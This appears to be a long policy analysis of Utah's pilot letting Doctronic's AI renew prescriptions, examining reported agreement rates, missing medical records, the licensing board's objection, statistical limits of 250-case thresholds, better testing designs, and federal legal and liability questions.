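The AI completed at most 26% of the requests, which looks inconsistent with the 72% it recommended for renewal in the first five months. The two percentages probably have different denominators. If the completed renewals were 72% of the cases that reached a decision, only about 830 requests reached one, and nearly 1,500 would have ended earlier. Alternatively, the figure for completed renewals may exclude those that a physician had to finish.

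The reason a request ended early matters a lot to patients. Someone who learns within a minute that their drug isn't on the list has lost very little, but someone who answers questions for 20 minutes and then gets no tablets may have delayed calling their own doctor. A breakdown of the reasons would show how useful the service is, and Doctronic should be able to produce one from its logs.

The 13 flagged renewals are the most worrying result so far, but they don't give an error rate because Nonalgorithmic doesn't report how many renewals the physicians reviewed. Thirteen would be about 2% of 600 renewals but 10% of 130. The count includes only renewals that both physicians considered unsafe, so it leaves out any that just one of them would have refused. The published figures don't link any of the 13 to a harmed patient.

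Ten volunteer clinicians are checking the company's figures for the state, which has not used an official auditor. This fits poorly with the state's assurance, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, that it verifies key figures rather than accepting them. The office told Reason in June that it was exploring a role for third-party auditors. Volunteers can do good work, but after nine months the pilot should already have had an independent count of its errors.

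### Why 97% and 91% differ

Doctronic has said publicly that its AI agrees with human doctors 97% of the time and that the pilot has had no adverse events. Nonalgorithmic notes that these figures are the company's own but does not explain how the 97% was measured, so any explanation for the gap is partly guesswork.

Including the escalated cases doesn't explain it, because that would lower the figure. Physicians agreed with the AI in 85 of every 100 cases (66 + 19) in the first five months.

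The AI may have improved, but if the 97% covers every renewal it recommended from January to September, improvement alone could explain the gap only under extreme conditions. Even if physicians agreed with every recommendation after the first five months, those later cases would have to make up two thirds of the total to raise the overall rate from 91% to 97%. The company could also have quoted only a recent month, in which case a modest improvement would be enough.

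A different definition of agreement seems a more likely explanation. The state's 91% does not count cases in which the physician wanted more information as agreement. If Doctronic counts a physician who asks for a blood test and then approves the renewal as having agreed, most of the remaining 9% would become agreement too. Both definitions are honest, but the state's is more useful for deciding whether the AI can act alone, because in phase two nobody would ask for that blood test in time.

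The contract requires Doctronic to report separate agreement rates for approvals and refusals to the state every month. The state could settle the question by publishing those reports with the number of cases behind each rate. Until then, 91% is the better figure to quote because it comes with an explanation of the other 9%.

### What the trial hasn't measured

No harm has been reported, but the reporting system could miss cases. Doctronic has to tell the state about complaints, and about any adverse outcome of a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who develops a dangerous heart rhythm from high potassium will go to a hospital. The hospital may never find out that an AI renewed the tablets, since the prescription carries a doctor's name, and it has no particular reason to contact the company. Phoning a sample of patients a month after each renewal could find more of these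 cases.

There is even less evidence on benefits. Three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had no robust data, only anecdotes. People had praised the service for working in several languages and at any hour, and some pharmacists found it convenient when a patient's prescription had run out.

The contract does not require Doctronic to report the best measures of benefit, how long a renewal takes and how satisfied patients are, until phase three. Establishing safety first makes sense, but under this timetable the state must cut physician review to a small sample before it learns how much time the service saves. The company could easily record waiting times from the first renewal.

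Even a good average time wouldn't show that patients took their medicines more reliably. To show that, the state would need to compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renewed through their own clinics. The office acknowledges that this is difficult because people choose whether to use the service. Those who do may be unusually organised or have fewer other options than most.

### Has the pilot advanced, and has Utah renewed it?

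Doctronic was still in phase one in May and can't have moved far beyond it by the end of September. Each medication group needs 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance, so fewer than 600 completed renewals would be enough for two groups at most. This assumes that renewals a physician had to finish don't count. If the groups are the nine classes in the formulary, covering them all would take at least 2,250 prescriptions, or nearly three years at the same pace.

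The original agreement ran until late October 2026. It allows Doctronic to ask for one extension of up to 12 months, while the state's *Frequently Asked Questions* now say that a participant can receive two extensions. In late October, the answers still said the office had to decide on any continuation. On 19 November, Nonalgorithmic wrote about the service in the present tense but didn't mention an extension, so it is unclear from the public record whether Utah has renewed the agreement.

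If the agreement ends, Doctronic has 30 days to give the state a written report covering any complaints, lawsuits and harm to users. That report would probably be the fullest account of the trial so far.

### Does the AI need to see the medical record?

The biggest dispute about the pilot is over what information the AI can access. It uses a dispensing record and the patient's answers. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a memorandum on whether to require more information.

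The memorandum acknowledges that a dispensing record leaves out falling kidney function, low blood pressure in the clinic, a recent pregnancy, and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant. The record also omits hospital discharge summaries showing that a doctor stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active, as in the lisinopril case.

The office's main defence is that clinicians often have no more information about a patient than the AI does. Emergency doctors regularly prescribe for people they have never met. Telehealth companies renew long-term medicines without the patient's earlier records, and pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. In ordinary clinics, a covering doctor may work through a queue of renewals with only a brief look at each patient's recent results. Requiring full records would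 therefore hold the AI to a standard that many human prescribers don't meet.

This is a fair point about medical practice, but the memorandum then weakens its own comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and usually prescribes a short course, and a local pharmacist may know the customer. The patient's history matters most in long-term treatment, which is the only kind Doctronic renews.

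The office considered three options:

- Option A would allow an AI renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's health record or the patient accepted a free video visit with a clinician.
- Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one or the other, but patients could decline both and give a reason.
- Option C would leave the pilot unchanged.

The office recommended Option B, mainly to protect access. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and argues that a strict rule would most burden the people most likely to benefit, such as rural residents and patients between doctors. The office also wants to learn from the reasons patients give for declining.

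The memorandum probably overstates the burden of Option A. A patient with no retrievable record could still get a renewal after one free video visit, which doesn't require a regular doctor or a long drive. The rule would exclude only people who refused both record retrieval and the visit, or who couldn't manage a video call. For a medicine such as apixaban, it seems reasonable to require one conversation with a clinician before months of automated renewals.

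The weakest step in the office's reasoning is its claim that the formulary already leaves out the drugs for which a full record matters most. Nonalgorithmic points out that the formulary includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and the heart failure drug sacubitril-valsartan, both of which need blood tests for safe use. The memorandum itself proposes that Doctronic release no apixaban without current laboratory results, so the AI would need a way to obtain them.

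Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, a group of physicians and researchers, made a related criticism in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 31 August 2026. They noted that public documents do not show that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. The state's second defence in May was that physicians still reviewed every renewal, but that review is designed to be temporary.

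Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Politico that the company's AI performs more checks than a typical visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. The claim about checks is plausible, since Schedule B requires questions in eight areas and a hurried doctor may ask none. The trial's results don't support the safety claim, because they don't compare the AI's patients with patients of human prescribers.

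The critics have the better argument on the central point. Software can read a discharge summary every time, which a busy covering doctor can't always do, so a pilot that withholds the summary gives up one of the AI's main potential advantages. Even with a full record, though, language models make mistakes, and a retrieved record can be out of date.

It isn't clear that even the milder Option B took effect. The state's published list of changes to Doctronic's contract doesn't mention medical records. The list does include the new rule on 250 prescriptions per group and the removal of two drugs. The memorandum had proposed removing one of them, flecainide. The other is butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets that can be habit-forming.

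### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, a majority of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the parties signed it in October, and its letter misdates the agreement to 6 January, the day of the public announcement. Schedule B had described the pilot as a chance for the state's medical board to learn and to shape policy.

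The board mainly argued that a renewal is a medical decision, in which a prescriber has to reassess the patient, look for side effects and new interactions, and decide whether the drug still works. At a meeting in March, several members had said the pilot amounted to practising medicine without a licence. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the chair, Alan Smith, feared nothing would change "until we have some deaths".

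Board members also asked whether doctors could opt out. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, said they couldn't, because the choice belonged to the patient. A doctor may authorise only six months of a medicine so that the patient has to come back for a check. Smith has said that he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed after six months. If an AI can extend the prescription, the doctor loses that way of bringing the patient back. The limit on consecutive AI renewals partly restores it, but only after the patient has received more of the medicine.

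The state refused the next day, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) described each sandbox agreement as a controlled test and said it had no interest in any company's financial results. It declined to suspend the pilot because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. The department also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. KUER noted that the reply didn't include those experts' overall conclusions.

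Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle made a similar point to Axios, citing physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase. That oversight was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, when patients had roughly the protection of an ordinary telehealth renewal. It didn't resolve the board's objection to letting the AI act alone, because that objection applies mainly to phases two and three.

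The board did not get the pilot suspended, but it gained influence over later ones. It has set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with the state office and comments on new proposals. Outside evaluators will also review new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. HealthDay reports that Nolla Health, the acne company, met the board before receiving approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of the company's prescriptions.

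### Three other prescribing pilots

Utah has approved three more companies, Legion Health, August AI and Nolla Health, to prescribe with AI. Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines. On 5 October 2026, the state announced pilots with August AI and Nolla Health, and another with Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic floor exercises and does not prescribe. Stevens (2026) described the announcement in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, as did other reporters.

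| Company | What the AI may authorise | Medicines | How physician review shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals | About 190 for common conditions | All in advance for 250 prescriptions per group, then all afterwards, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | Renewals | A short list of psychiatric medicines | All in advance until it meets its benchmarks, then less |
| August AI | Renewals | Long-term medicines for stable adults | All in advance, then afterwards |
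| Nolla Health | First prescriptions and renewals | Eight acne creams and gels | All in advance for 100 patients, all afterwards for the next 400, then at least 10% a month |

The French news site SocialMag's *L'Utah autorise les prescriptions médicales par intelligence artificielle* reports that Legion has covered 15 medicines since April at $19 a month. The state says its shortest renewal list has roughly 20. Either way, Legion's pilot is easier to supervise than one that covers nine classes, because it handles a few related drugs. But a psychiatric patient whose mood is getting worse may not recognise it or may not want to tell a chatbot.

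August AI's pilot is the most similar to Doctronic's, but its system also screens for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight. Doctronic's formulary includes at least ten antidepressants, yet Schedule B does not include suicidal thoughts in the eight points that Doctronic's AI must cover. Patients might mention such thoughts when the AI asks its general question about symptoms, but a direct question would be much safer.

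Nolla Health differs most from the others because its AI decides whether someone should start a medicine. The patient photographs their face from five angles, and the app scores the acne, considers the patient's medical history and picks a treatment from the list. A human reviewer (two, according to Holland & Knight) then checks the choice. The app costs about $5 a month and specially mixed creams cost about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit.

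Nolla's conditions for reducing review are much clearer than Doctronic's. The AI and the reviewing physicians must agree on at least 95% of prescriptions, and the AI must catch every hard stop, meaning a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug. Doctronic's signed agreement names physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum. The two tasks differ, but a result of 91% would not have met Nolla's standard.

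Nolla also has to review more patients for each medicine. A hundred patients across eight products is about 12 each, whereas Doctronic's original rule allowed 250 patients across 192 medicines, or little more than one each.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, has warned of a slippery slope from renewals to diagnosis. Utah's approval of Nolla partly supports his warning, since the state went from AI renewals to AI diagnosis in under a year. AI's role may expand further, since Doctronic's founders told Fortune they hope to offer new prescriptions in low-risk situations, such as antibiotics. According to TechTarget, the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello is concerned about a less visible expansion, in which a company makes large changes to an approved AI system without the scrutiny the system first received.

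A first prescription isn't always riskier than a renewal, though. Boyd told KPCW that acne is common and comparatively low risk (*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). The most likely side effects of these creams are redness, dryness and peeling, and the patient can stop using them. Nolla's AI can also see the condition it is treating. But Doctronic's AI can't measure potassium or kidney function when it renews a blood pressure tablet, and the patient may feel well while either gets worse.

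Utah may soon be able to test how much medical records would help. It has signed broader agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health that let both hospital systems test AI tools and report the results. Intermountain expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, so it has a strong reason to save doctors' time. If either system tried automated renewals, its AI could read its own patients' notes and test results. Researchers could then give the AI the same requests with and without those records and count how many discontinued medicines it would renew in each case.

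## How many checked cases justify letting the system act alone?

Utah's renewal pilots let an AI send prescriptions without advance review once doctors have checked a set number of its decisions, typically 250, and mostly agreed with them. This is a reasonable test for common mistakes but a weak one for rare and serious harm, because a doctor can agree with a dangerous renewal and 250 cases are too few to reveal a danger that affects one patient in a thousand.

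### Agreement is not the same as safety

In a made-up example, an AI recommends 1,000 renewals, ten of them for medicines that a hospital has stopped. Neither the AI nor the reviewing doctor can see the hospital's letters. The doctor asks for blood tests in 20 other cases, all of which come back normal, and approves the other 980 renewals. The AI and the doctor therefore agree in 98% of cases, including all ten dangerous renewals.

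The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that an analysis of each disagreement between Doctronic's AI and a physician found generally mild risks. Such an analysis would cover the 20 harmless cases in the example, but it too would miss the ten stopped medicines.

Reviewers may also have a stake in the result. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), the company's monthly reports include observations by its "in-house licensed physicians". These doctors may be honest, but they know that disagreements could delay their employer's next phase. For pilots that start new treatments, such as Nolla Health's, the office requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage. It doesn't specify whether they must be independent of the company or only of each other.

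According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, which is a good sign that its decisions aren't eccentric, but the slides give no figures. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians graded an AI's answers on 1,296 points. On average, each matched a reference based on the others' grades 92.3% of the time. Grading answers is different from prescribing, but if doctors disagree nearly as often over renewals, a 99% agreement rate would need explaining. The requests may have been very easy, or the reviewers may have been deferring to the AI.

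Doctors who review renewals also rarely learn what happened to the patient. The Utah Medical Licensing Board warned of slow harm to patients who stay on an outdated treatment, and a review on the day of the renewal can't detect that harm.

### What the 99.2% study tested

Doctronic's best-known figure is the 99.2% match between its AI's treatment plans and clinicians' plans. It comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, the study of 500 urgent-care visits attached to the company's proposal. The top diagnosis matched in only 81% of visits. According to the company's summary, the AI invented no clinical facts. Experts reviewed the visits where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them, but the summary doesn't include the share in which the clinician did better.

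The AI and the clinician gave different diagnoses in about 95 visits but different plans in only four, so their plans matched in at least 91 of the visits where they disagreed about the diagnosis. This may be harmless, since a cold and a mild sinus infection can both call for rest and painkillers. But because the plans usually matched even when the diagnoses differed, comparing plans is not a sensitive way to find errors.

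With 496 matches in 500, the true rate is probably between 98.0% and 99.8%, so chance is a minor problem. The larger problem is that the 99.2% measures how often one plan matched another, not whether patients got better or came to harm. The study also didn't test renewals.

*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, found that most studies of medical AI agents rely on public datasets, past records, simulations or limited expert evaluation. Such studies can justify a supervised trial, but they can't show how often unsupervised prescription renewals harm patients.

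### What 250 cases without harm rule out

Suppose every renewal has the same small chance, p, of harming the patient. The chance that n renewals in a row do no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- Taking natural logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
- For a small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n

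Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Renewals without harm | 95% upper limit on the harm rate | As a frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 in 33 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1 in 83 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 in 333 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

A record of 250 renewals with no harm is compatible with a system that harms nobody and with one that harms one patient in 83, so the limit isn't an estimate of the harm rate. At the higher rate, a system that handled 10,000 renewals a year would harm about 120 people.

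Ruling out a harm rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prescription renewals with no harm. If one renewal causes harm, the number needed rises to about 47,000. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months. At that pace, it would take more than 37 years to reach 30,000.

Whether a pilot needs to rule out a rate that low depends on the harm. A rate of 1 in 83 might be acceptable for drowsiness from a hay fever tablet, but it clearly isn't for a fatal bleed on apixaban.

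The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent and similar. Ten renewals for one healthy patient provide much less evidence than one renewal for each of ten patients. If 250 renewals are split evenly among five anticlotting drugs, the limit for any one drug is about 6%, unless the drugs share the same risks.

The most doubtful assumption is that somebody would notice the harm. Doctronic has to report only the harm it becomes aware of. If it learns of just one in ten harmed patients, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as about 12% even after 250 renewals without a report.

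### Utah's thresholds as statistical tests

An agreement rate is also uncertain when it is based on few cases. If doctors agree with an AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. This uncertainty matters for Nolla Health, which must reach 95% agreement and whose first stage covers 100 patients.

Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, must meet a stricter standard. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000. The last column of the table below gives the range of true agreement rates consistent with barely passing.

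| Pilot and stage | Required agreement | Most disagreements allowed | Plausible true rate after a bare pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health, first 100 | At least 95% | 5 | 89% to 98% |
| Legion Health, first 250 | Above 98% | 4 | 96% to 99.6% |
| Legion Health, next 1,000 | Above 99% | 9 | 98.3% to 99.6% |
| Doctronic, first 250 per group | No minimum in the signed agreement | Not set | Not applicable |

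With only 100 cases, the result depends heavily on luck. An AI with a true agreement rate of 93% would reach Nolla's threshold about 29% of the time, and one with a true rate of 95% would miss it about 38% of the time. Legion's first stage is harder to pass by luck, since an AI with a true rate of 97% would pass it only about 13% of the time.

A state that wants to be confident that the true agreement rate is above 95% should require a higher observed rate. In 250 cases, that means no more than five disagreements, or 98% agreement. Legion's rule comes close to this. Doctronic's early result of 91% would have failed both Legion's and Nolla's standards.

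Nolla's other condition, that the AI catch every hard stop, is closer to a test of safety, but its strength depends on how many patients should trigger a hard stop. If 20 of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the AI catches all 20, it could still miss up to about 14% of hard stops in the long run.

### What a monthly sample can find

In the last stage, doctors review only a sample of renewals, which for Doctronic is 5–10% a month. Suppose 1 renewal in 1,000 is harmful and the AI sends 1,000 in a month. If doctors review 10% at random, the chance that their 100 cases include a harmful one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. With a 5% sample, it is about 5%. If the sample does include a harmful renewal, the doctor still has to recognise the problem.

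It would take seven months for the chance of having sampled at least one harmful renewal to reach 50%. By then the AI would probably have sent about seven harmful renewals, about six of which no doctor would have seen. Doctronic's actual volume is much smaller. At its pace up to September, a 10% sample would be fewer than seven renewals a month.

Random sampling works well for common errors. If 5% of renewals were unsuitable, a random sample of 100 would include about five, and almost certainly at least one. For rare errors, the doctors should spend most of their review time on the riskiest drugs.

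Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 renewals are for drugs such as apixaban, and that these account for 80% of the harmful renewals. If doctors review 80 of those 100 and 20 of the other 900, they have about a 64% chance of reviewing any given harmful renewal, compared with 10% if they review 100 renewals at random. To estimate the overall error rate, they would have to count each of the 80 as 1.25 renewals and each of the 20 as 45.

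Software can also screen every case. Doctronic proposes having a language model review all patient interactions. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, an automated grader matched the physicians' majority verdict 94.5% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians matched one another. The grader worked from prepared scoring criteria, which makes the task easier. Such a screen could help doctors choose which renewals to review, but if it reads only the conversation and the dispensing record, it will miss a stopped drug that appears in neither.

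### Better ways to test

Many of the 30,000 cases could come from running the AI silently alongside normal care. The AI records what it would do with each request, the doctor decides without seeing its answer, and only the doctor's decision is carried out. This protects patients from the AI's mistakes and prevents automation bias from inflating the agreement rate. Researchers would examine every case in which the AI would have renewed a drug that the doctor stopped. This design can't measure how the AI's decisions affect patients, and it tests the AI's conversations with patients only if they answer its questions too.

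Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use, so testers should also plant some. They could write 300 test requests for drugs that should not be renewed. In one, a hospital might have stopped the drug, but the patient mentions the stay only if asked. If the AI catches all 300, the rule of three puts its miss rate for such requests below about 1%. Waiting for 300 real ones could take years. But testers can plant only the mistakes they have thought of. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that independent auditors and academic organisations stress-test the safeguards for pilots that start new treatments.

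Researchers have to follow patients to find out whether they come to harm. With consent, they could link each renewal to later blood tests, hospital admissions and deaths. A month of follow-up might catch dangerous potassium levels, but an outdated treatment may take a year or more to cause harm. Many people who take heart medicines go to hospital anyway, so the number of admissions means little without a comparison group.

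A randomised comparison would be fairest because it would remove the self-selection problem that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges. If everyone who asked for an AI renewal agreed to be randomly assigned to the AI or a clinician, the two groups would otherwise be similar.

The number of patients needed depends on how common the outcome is. If ordinary renewals seriously harm 1 patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. But if 30% of patients usually run out of tablets for a week or more, about 1,250 in each group are enough to detect a fall to 25%. A trial could therefore establish the main benefit of AI renewals long before it could detect an increase in rare harms.

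Small trials leave even large differences uncertain. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared an AI with primary care doctors in telehealth consultations, with 30 in each group. The doctors scored 90.0% for the quality of their management plans and the AI scored 81.7%, but the plausible ranges overlapped, at 80.8% to 96.7% for the doctors and 71.7% to 90.0% for the AI.

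### When the model changes

These results apply only to the version that researchers tested. If a company replaces its language model after 1,000 harmless renewals, the count for the new version starts at zero. The old record is still relevant if little has changed, but someone has to show that the change is small.

In its proposal, Doctronic promises to update its clinical guidelines and safety limits regularly and to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. The agreement doesn't require a changed system to return to an earlier phase. TechTarget reported a warning from Michelle Mello that applies here: vendors may be able to make significant changes with less scrutiny after approval. The state's slides do list checks for model drift, a gradual change in performance, among the approaches it is considering for the long term.

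A practical rule would be to keep a fixed set of past and planted requests and run every new version on it before release. If the new version made no new dangerous decisions in 3,000 requests, the rate of such decisions on similar requests would probably be below 0.1%. A small wording change might need only this test, while a new model should also go back to having doctors review its decisions before they take effect.

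Each request should go through the system several times, because the same version can give different answers to the same request. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested an AI agent that sorts patients' home readings by urgency. The agent sorted the same 100 readings five times and gave identical answers for 83 of them. It was less consistent on urgent readings than overall (0.62 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect), although the figure for urgent readings is based on only a few.

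Some events should trigger full review immediately. Pilots that start new treatments must report a severe adverse event to state regulators within 24 hours and then return to having physicians review every case. The same rule would suit prescription renewals.

### Does anyone measure ordinary renewals this strictly?

Supporters of the pilots can fairly reply that new doctors don't have to complete 30,000 harmless renewals before working alone. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made a similar point about covering doctors, but acknowledges that precise national data on how closely they review each request are limited. N. Lance Downing, a practising physician who teaches at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive that he doesn't see AI renewals as a major concern.

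This is a good argument against demanding proof of near-perfect safety, but it doesn't justify skipping the measurement, partly because one mistake by an AI can affect far more patients than one doctor's mistake. If one doctor in a hundred wrongly believes that a drug needs no blood tests, roughly 1% of patients on the drug are at risk, but all of them are at risk if an AI that replaces all hundred doctors makes the same mistake.

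Without data on ordinary renewals, neither Doctronic nor its critics can show whether the AI is safer or more dangerous than a hurried doctor.

A useful study would compare AI renewals with ordinary ones for similar patients taking the same drugs. Reviewers with full medical records, including hospital letters and test results, would judge the renewals without knowing which were which. They would count wrong doses, overdue tests and renewals of stopped drugs in both groups.

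The comparison should include everyone who requested a renewal, even those who didn't get one. If researchers count only the prescriptions the AI sends, an AI that escalates every difficult case will look safe. They also need to count the doses patients miss while waiting, or a clinic that takes two weeks to answer will look safe too.

The state would also have to decide in advance how much worse than usual care the AI could be and still pass. Suppose 5% of ordinary renewals are unsuitable. To show with reasonable confidence that the AI's rate is no more than two percentage points higher, reviewers would need about 1,500 AI renewals and 1,500 ordinary ones, which a large health system could collect fairly quickly. An AI with a 4% rate would be at least as good as usual care by this measure, but if the doctors' rate turned out to be 1%, the same AI would quadruple the number of unsuitable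 renewals.

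## Who may authorise an AI prescription, and who answers for harm?

An AI prescription raises three separate legal questions in the US: whether the state permits it, whether federal drug law requires a human prescriber, and whether the software is a medical device. Utah has settled only the first. A state can promise not to punish a company whose software renews prescriptions, but it can't change the federal rules on who may authorise a drug or which software needs official review. If a renewal harms someone, who pays depends on ordinary negligence law and on the contract the patient accepted on the company's website.

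### What Utah can waive

States license doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and they can penalise anyone who practises without a licence. A Utah law of 2024 lets the state's AI office and its licensing division agree not to enforce some of these rules against a company that is testing a product. In its contract with Doctronic, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the division makes three promises:

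- It won't act against the company for unlicensed practice when the AI authorises a renewal.
- It won't enforce parts of the telehealth law, provided the AI meets the remaining requirements.
- It won't discipline a clinician for unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber.

These promises cover only renewals under the pilot, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Holland & Knight point out that Utah's agreements of this kind do not shield companies from lawsuits or change the professional standard of care.

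The third promise protects only a named prescriber who "does not interact directly with a patient or other health care provider". A physician who telephones the patient to ask about a hospital stay is therefore subject to the ordinary rules. The state presumably wanted doctors who practise in the normal way to remain accountable under those rules, but the condition gives more protection to clinicians who are less involved in the patient's care.

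Utah has also described the arrangement in two ways that are hard to reconcile. The contract grants "regulatory mitigation only" and does not approve the company's AI. But the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the pilot the first "state-approved program" in which an AI can legally take part in medical decisions about renewals. The contract is the better guide because it binds the parties. Under its terms, Utah has agreed not to enforce certain rules if conditions are met, but it has not licensed the AI.

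Officials defend this as a way to learn before they legislate. KPCW reports that they hope the newer pilots, which have outside evaluators, will help shape the state's standards for safety and transparency.

### Does federal law require a human prescriber?

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law" to administer it, and may refill it only with the prescriber's authorisation. Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh examined the Utah pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026. Gerke told Technology Networks that the statute, on its plain meaning, requires a licensed human, so the pilot "might be a violation of the law". A state waiver doesn't resolve this, because Utah can't waive federal law.

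Doctronic's contract with patients, its *Terms of Service* as of November 2026, names a licensed physician as the prescriber of every renewal, "whether or not that physician reviews" it. The software authorises each renewal under that physician's protocol, and the renewal counts as the physician's own practice of medicine. On this view, the prescriber is still a human, who made the decision in advance by setting the rules.

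The argument has some merit, because doctors have long written protocols that let nurses or pharmacists renew routine medicines without asking each time. But those nurses and pharmacists hold their own licences and can depart from the protocol when something looks wrong. Doctronic's contract with the state also weakens the argument, since it permits the company to "authorize the renewal" using its AI. And it's hard to see why the named physician would need a promise of protection from discipline if they were practising medicine in the usual sense.

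Emergency refills give Utah a stronger precedent. Only Arizona and Oklahoma limit them to declared emergencies, according to a legal review that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites. The federal statute, read strictly, seems to forbid these refills too, yet they are a normal part of pharmacy practice. Federal tolerance of emergency refills doesn't make AI prescribing lawful, though, and a licensed pharmacist still decides whether to dispense an emergency refill.

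The federal question also depends on the phase of the pilot. As long as a physician approves each renewal in advance, a licensed practitioner has clearly authorised it. Doctronic needs the protocol argument only when the AI sends prescriptions before a physician reviews them, or without any physician review.

Congress could remove the doubt by passing the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the House of Representatives. It would count an AI system as a practitioner if a state statute authorised the system to prescribe the drug and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, cleared or authorised the system. Gerke still described the bill as a proposal in 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law by then. Even if it passed, Utah's pilot might not qualify, because Doctronic's AI prescribes under a waiver agreement rather than a statute, and Gerke said the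 tool did not appear to have gone through FDA review.

### Is the software a medical device?

States regulate the practice of medicine, but the FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. Gerke says that if Doctronic's AI is a device, the company would typically need FDA authorisation before offering it to patients, even in a pilot. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants Utah to suspend the pilot, says the *New England Journal* article concludes that the chatbot "should probably be considered a device".

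Federal law defines a device mainly by its intended purpose, and software intended to help treat a disease can qualify. In 2016 Congress excluded several types of software from the definition, and Doctronic could try to rely on two of the exclusions.

One covers administrative support, such as scheduling and billing. Doctronic's proposal to the state describes refills as "repetitive administrative tasks", which is hard to reconcile with its promise of a medical assessment that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes that promise in its discussion of the FDA's role.

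The other exclusion covers decision-support software that makes recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the reasons for them. The FDA relaxed its guidance on this exclusion somewhat in January 2026. For example, it said it would generally not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The software must still meet the other conditions, including that a professional receives the recommendation and can check its basis.

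In the first phase of Utah's pilot, the part of the software that makes recommendations to a reviewing physician might fit that description. In the second phase, the prescription reaches the pharmacy before any physician has read it, so the exclusion no longer seems to apply. The same software could become a regulated device with no change to its code, only because the physician's review comes after the prescription instead of before it.

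The FDA has not intervened in the pilot so far, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had signalled it did not plan to. A decision not to enforce a rule doesn't make the conduct lawful, however, and the agency could still decide to act. Only the federal government can bring proceedings to enforce the Act. At most, an injured patient could cite a violation as evidence of negligence in an ordinary lawsuit.

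Federal law has its own route for testing unapproved devices on patients, the investigational device exemption. It generally requires ethics board review and participants' informed consent, and the FDA must first approve studies of riskier devices. This route would have been slower than a state agreement, but it would have made the pilot's legal position much clearer.

### One wrong renewal, several possible defendants

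Suppose the woman whose hospital stopped her lisinopril asks Doctronic to renew it. The pilot has reached its second phase, so no physician checks the request in advance. The AI asks about changes in her chronic conditions, she says there are none, and it sends the prescription. Two weeks later she is back in hospital with a dangerous heart rhythm caused by high potassium, and her losses come to $100,000. To win a negligence claim, she must show that someone owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the harm.

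Doctronic, the company that runs the service, is the obvious defendant. Its contract with the state makes it "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and preserves all legal remedies for people the AI harms. A harmed patient could argue that Doctronic asked a poor question and chose to renew heart medicines without seeing hospital letters.

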